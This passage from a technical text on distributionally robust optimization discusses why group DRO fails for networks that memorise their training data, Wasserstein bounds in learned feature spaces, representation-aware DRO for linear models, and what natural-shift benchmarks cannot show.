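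This method can fail when a large network memorises training examples. The network can use the background to classify most training images and memorise the few exceptions, so that its training loss is close to zero in every group. Reweighting the groups then has almost no effect, although the network still fails on new birds in unusual surroundings. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO fails in this way for networks able to fit all their training data. Combining it with a stronger penalty on the weights or with early stopping raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

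Here the regularisation penalty prevents the network from memorising the exceptions, and DRO's reweighting then gives errors on those exceptions more weight in the loss. With a penalty alone, the background could remain the easier feature for the network to use.

Group DRO needs group labels in the training data and a target close to a mixture of the groups. If the groups are old hospitals and the target is a new one, the labels are available, but the new hospital may not resemble any mixture of the old ones. This may explain why group DRO did well on the bird images but not on the WILDS hospitals. In the tabular benchmark, the groups were sexes or hours of the day, while most of the targets were other places.

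### Measuring distance in a feature space

One possible response to these failures is to measure distance between features instead of pixels. We could map each image x to features φ(x), such as the last hidden layer of a large pre-trained network, and apply a classifier g to them. The inequality from the first section then applies with Lip(g) and the W1 distance between the two feature distributions. If the features depend on the bird but not the background, changing the background leaves them unchanged, so the W1 distance for that shift is zero.

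Chen and Xia state their bound for both raw inputs and learned features. They tested it on enzyme data, coloured digits and PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), and report that the results support the theory. Feature distances can be practical to estimate because a few hundred features replace many thousands of pixels.

The choice of features determines which changes count as covariate shift and which as concept shift. Suppose φ records only the background in the bird example. In both the source and the target, half the images show water, so the distance between the feature distributions is zero. The classifier's error still rises from 5% to 50%, however smooth it is. The whole change is concept shift in these features, because 95% of images with water show waterbirds in the source and 50% do in the target. The label distributions differ by 0.45 at each background, which accounts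 for the entire rise in error.

Features that record the bird would give a distance of zero and no concept shift. Without target labels, the two feature maps look equally good, because neither shows any covariate shift. A small distance in feature space is therefore reassuring only if we have reason to believe the labels depend on the features the same way in both places.

A guarantee for features also implies little about pixels unless φ is smooth, as with the CIFAR-10 features in the previous section. The feature ball may contain combinations of features that no real image produces, and then the worst case is too pessimistic.

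Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take an intermediate approach for linear models. They keep the original inputs but make it harder for the adversary to change certain combinations of them found to be predictive in earlier studies or other datasets. The result is again a regularised regression, with a weaker penalty along those combinations.

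In a simple case, let θ be a unit vector that gives one such combination, and let the squared cost of a change Δ be ‖Δ‖² + λ(θ·Δ)². The dual norm of the weights w is then

√( ‖w‖² − (λ/(1 + λ))·(θ·w)² ).

With λ = 3 and θ = (0.6, 0.8), the norm of the weights (3, 4), which point along θ, falls from 5 to 2.5, while the weights (4, −3), which are at right angles to θ, keep a norm of 5. At a positive radius, training therefore favours models that rely on the known combination.

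Wang and colleagues prove that their confidence regions are more likely than standard ones to contain the model parameters of future populations if those populations share the same representation. Simulations and an application to single-cell biology support the method, which can also rely less on combinations that are unhelpful. But if the trusted combination were the background in the bird example, removing its penalty would cause the radius at which training favours the background to fall from about 0.33 to 0.27. The method helps when the outside knowledge identifies what stays stable, but the current sample may not show whether it does.

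### What natural-shift benchmarks cannot isolate

A single natural shift usually changes several things at once. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 commentary, describes an online retailer whose churn model became much less accurate for customers who joined after a marketing campaign, and identifies two types of shift in this case, one of them a change in the mix of customers. A robust model's accuracy on the new customers would reflect the combined effect of both shifts, so a loss on one could offset a gain on the other.

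Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky's decomposition helps separate the effects, and they use it to help explain why some adaptation methods fail on satellite images. Its results depend on which features were recorded, as the language example shows. It also divides one model's drop in accuracy into parts, which are not distances between distributions. We cannot determine from a benchmark that reports only accuracy whether the target distribution lay inside the ball that a method protected against.

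A few targets are not enough to test a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a robust model is one point less accurate than ERM on nine possible targets and 20 points more accurate on a tenth. A benchmark with three targets chosen at random from the ten has a 70% chance of leaving out the tenth, in which case ERM is more accurate on every target tested. Poor average results therefore do not refute DRO's guarantee, although they matter to anyone who expects ordinary targets.

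To test whether smoothness itself helps, researchers would need to run the previous section's matched comparison on natural shifts and estimate the size of each shift in the norm used for training. The software library described in *DRO* (2025) makes part of this easier. It supports 79 combinations of 14 DRO formulations, including Wasserstein and f-divergence balls, and nine kinds of underlying model. According to the paper, practical applications do not yet fully realise the strengths of DRO, partly because of tools that cover only one formulation. Better tools would allow fairer comparisons of training methods, but they would not provide labels from the target.
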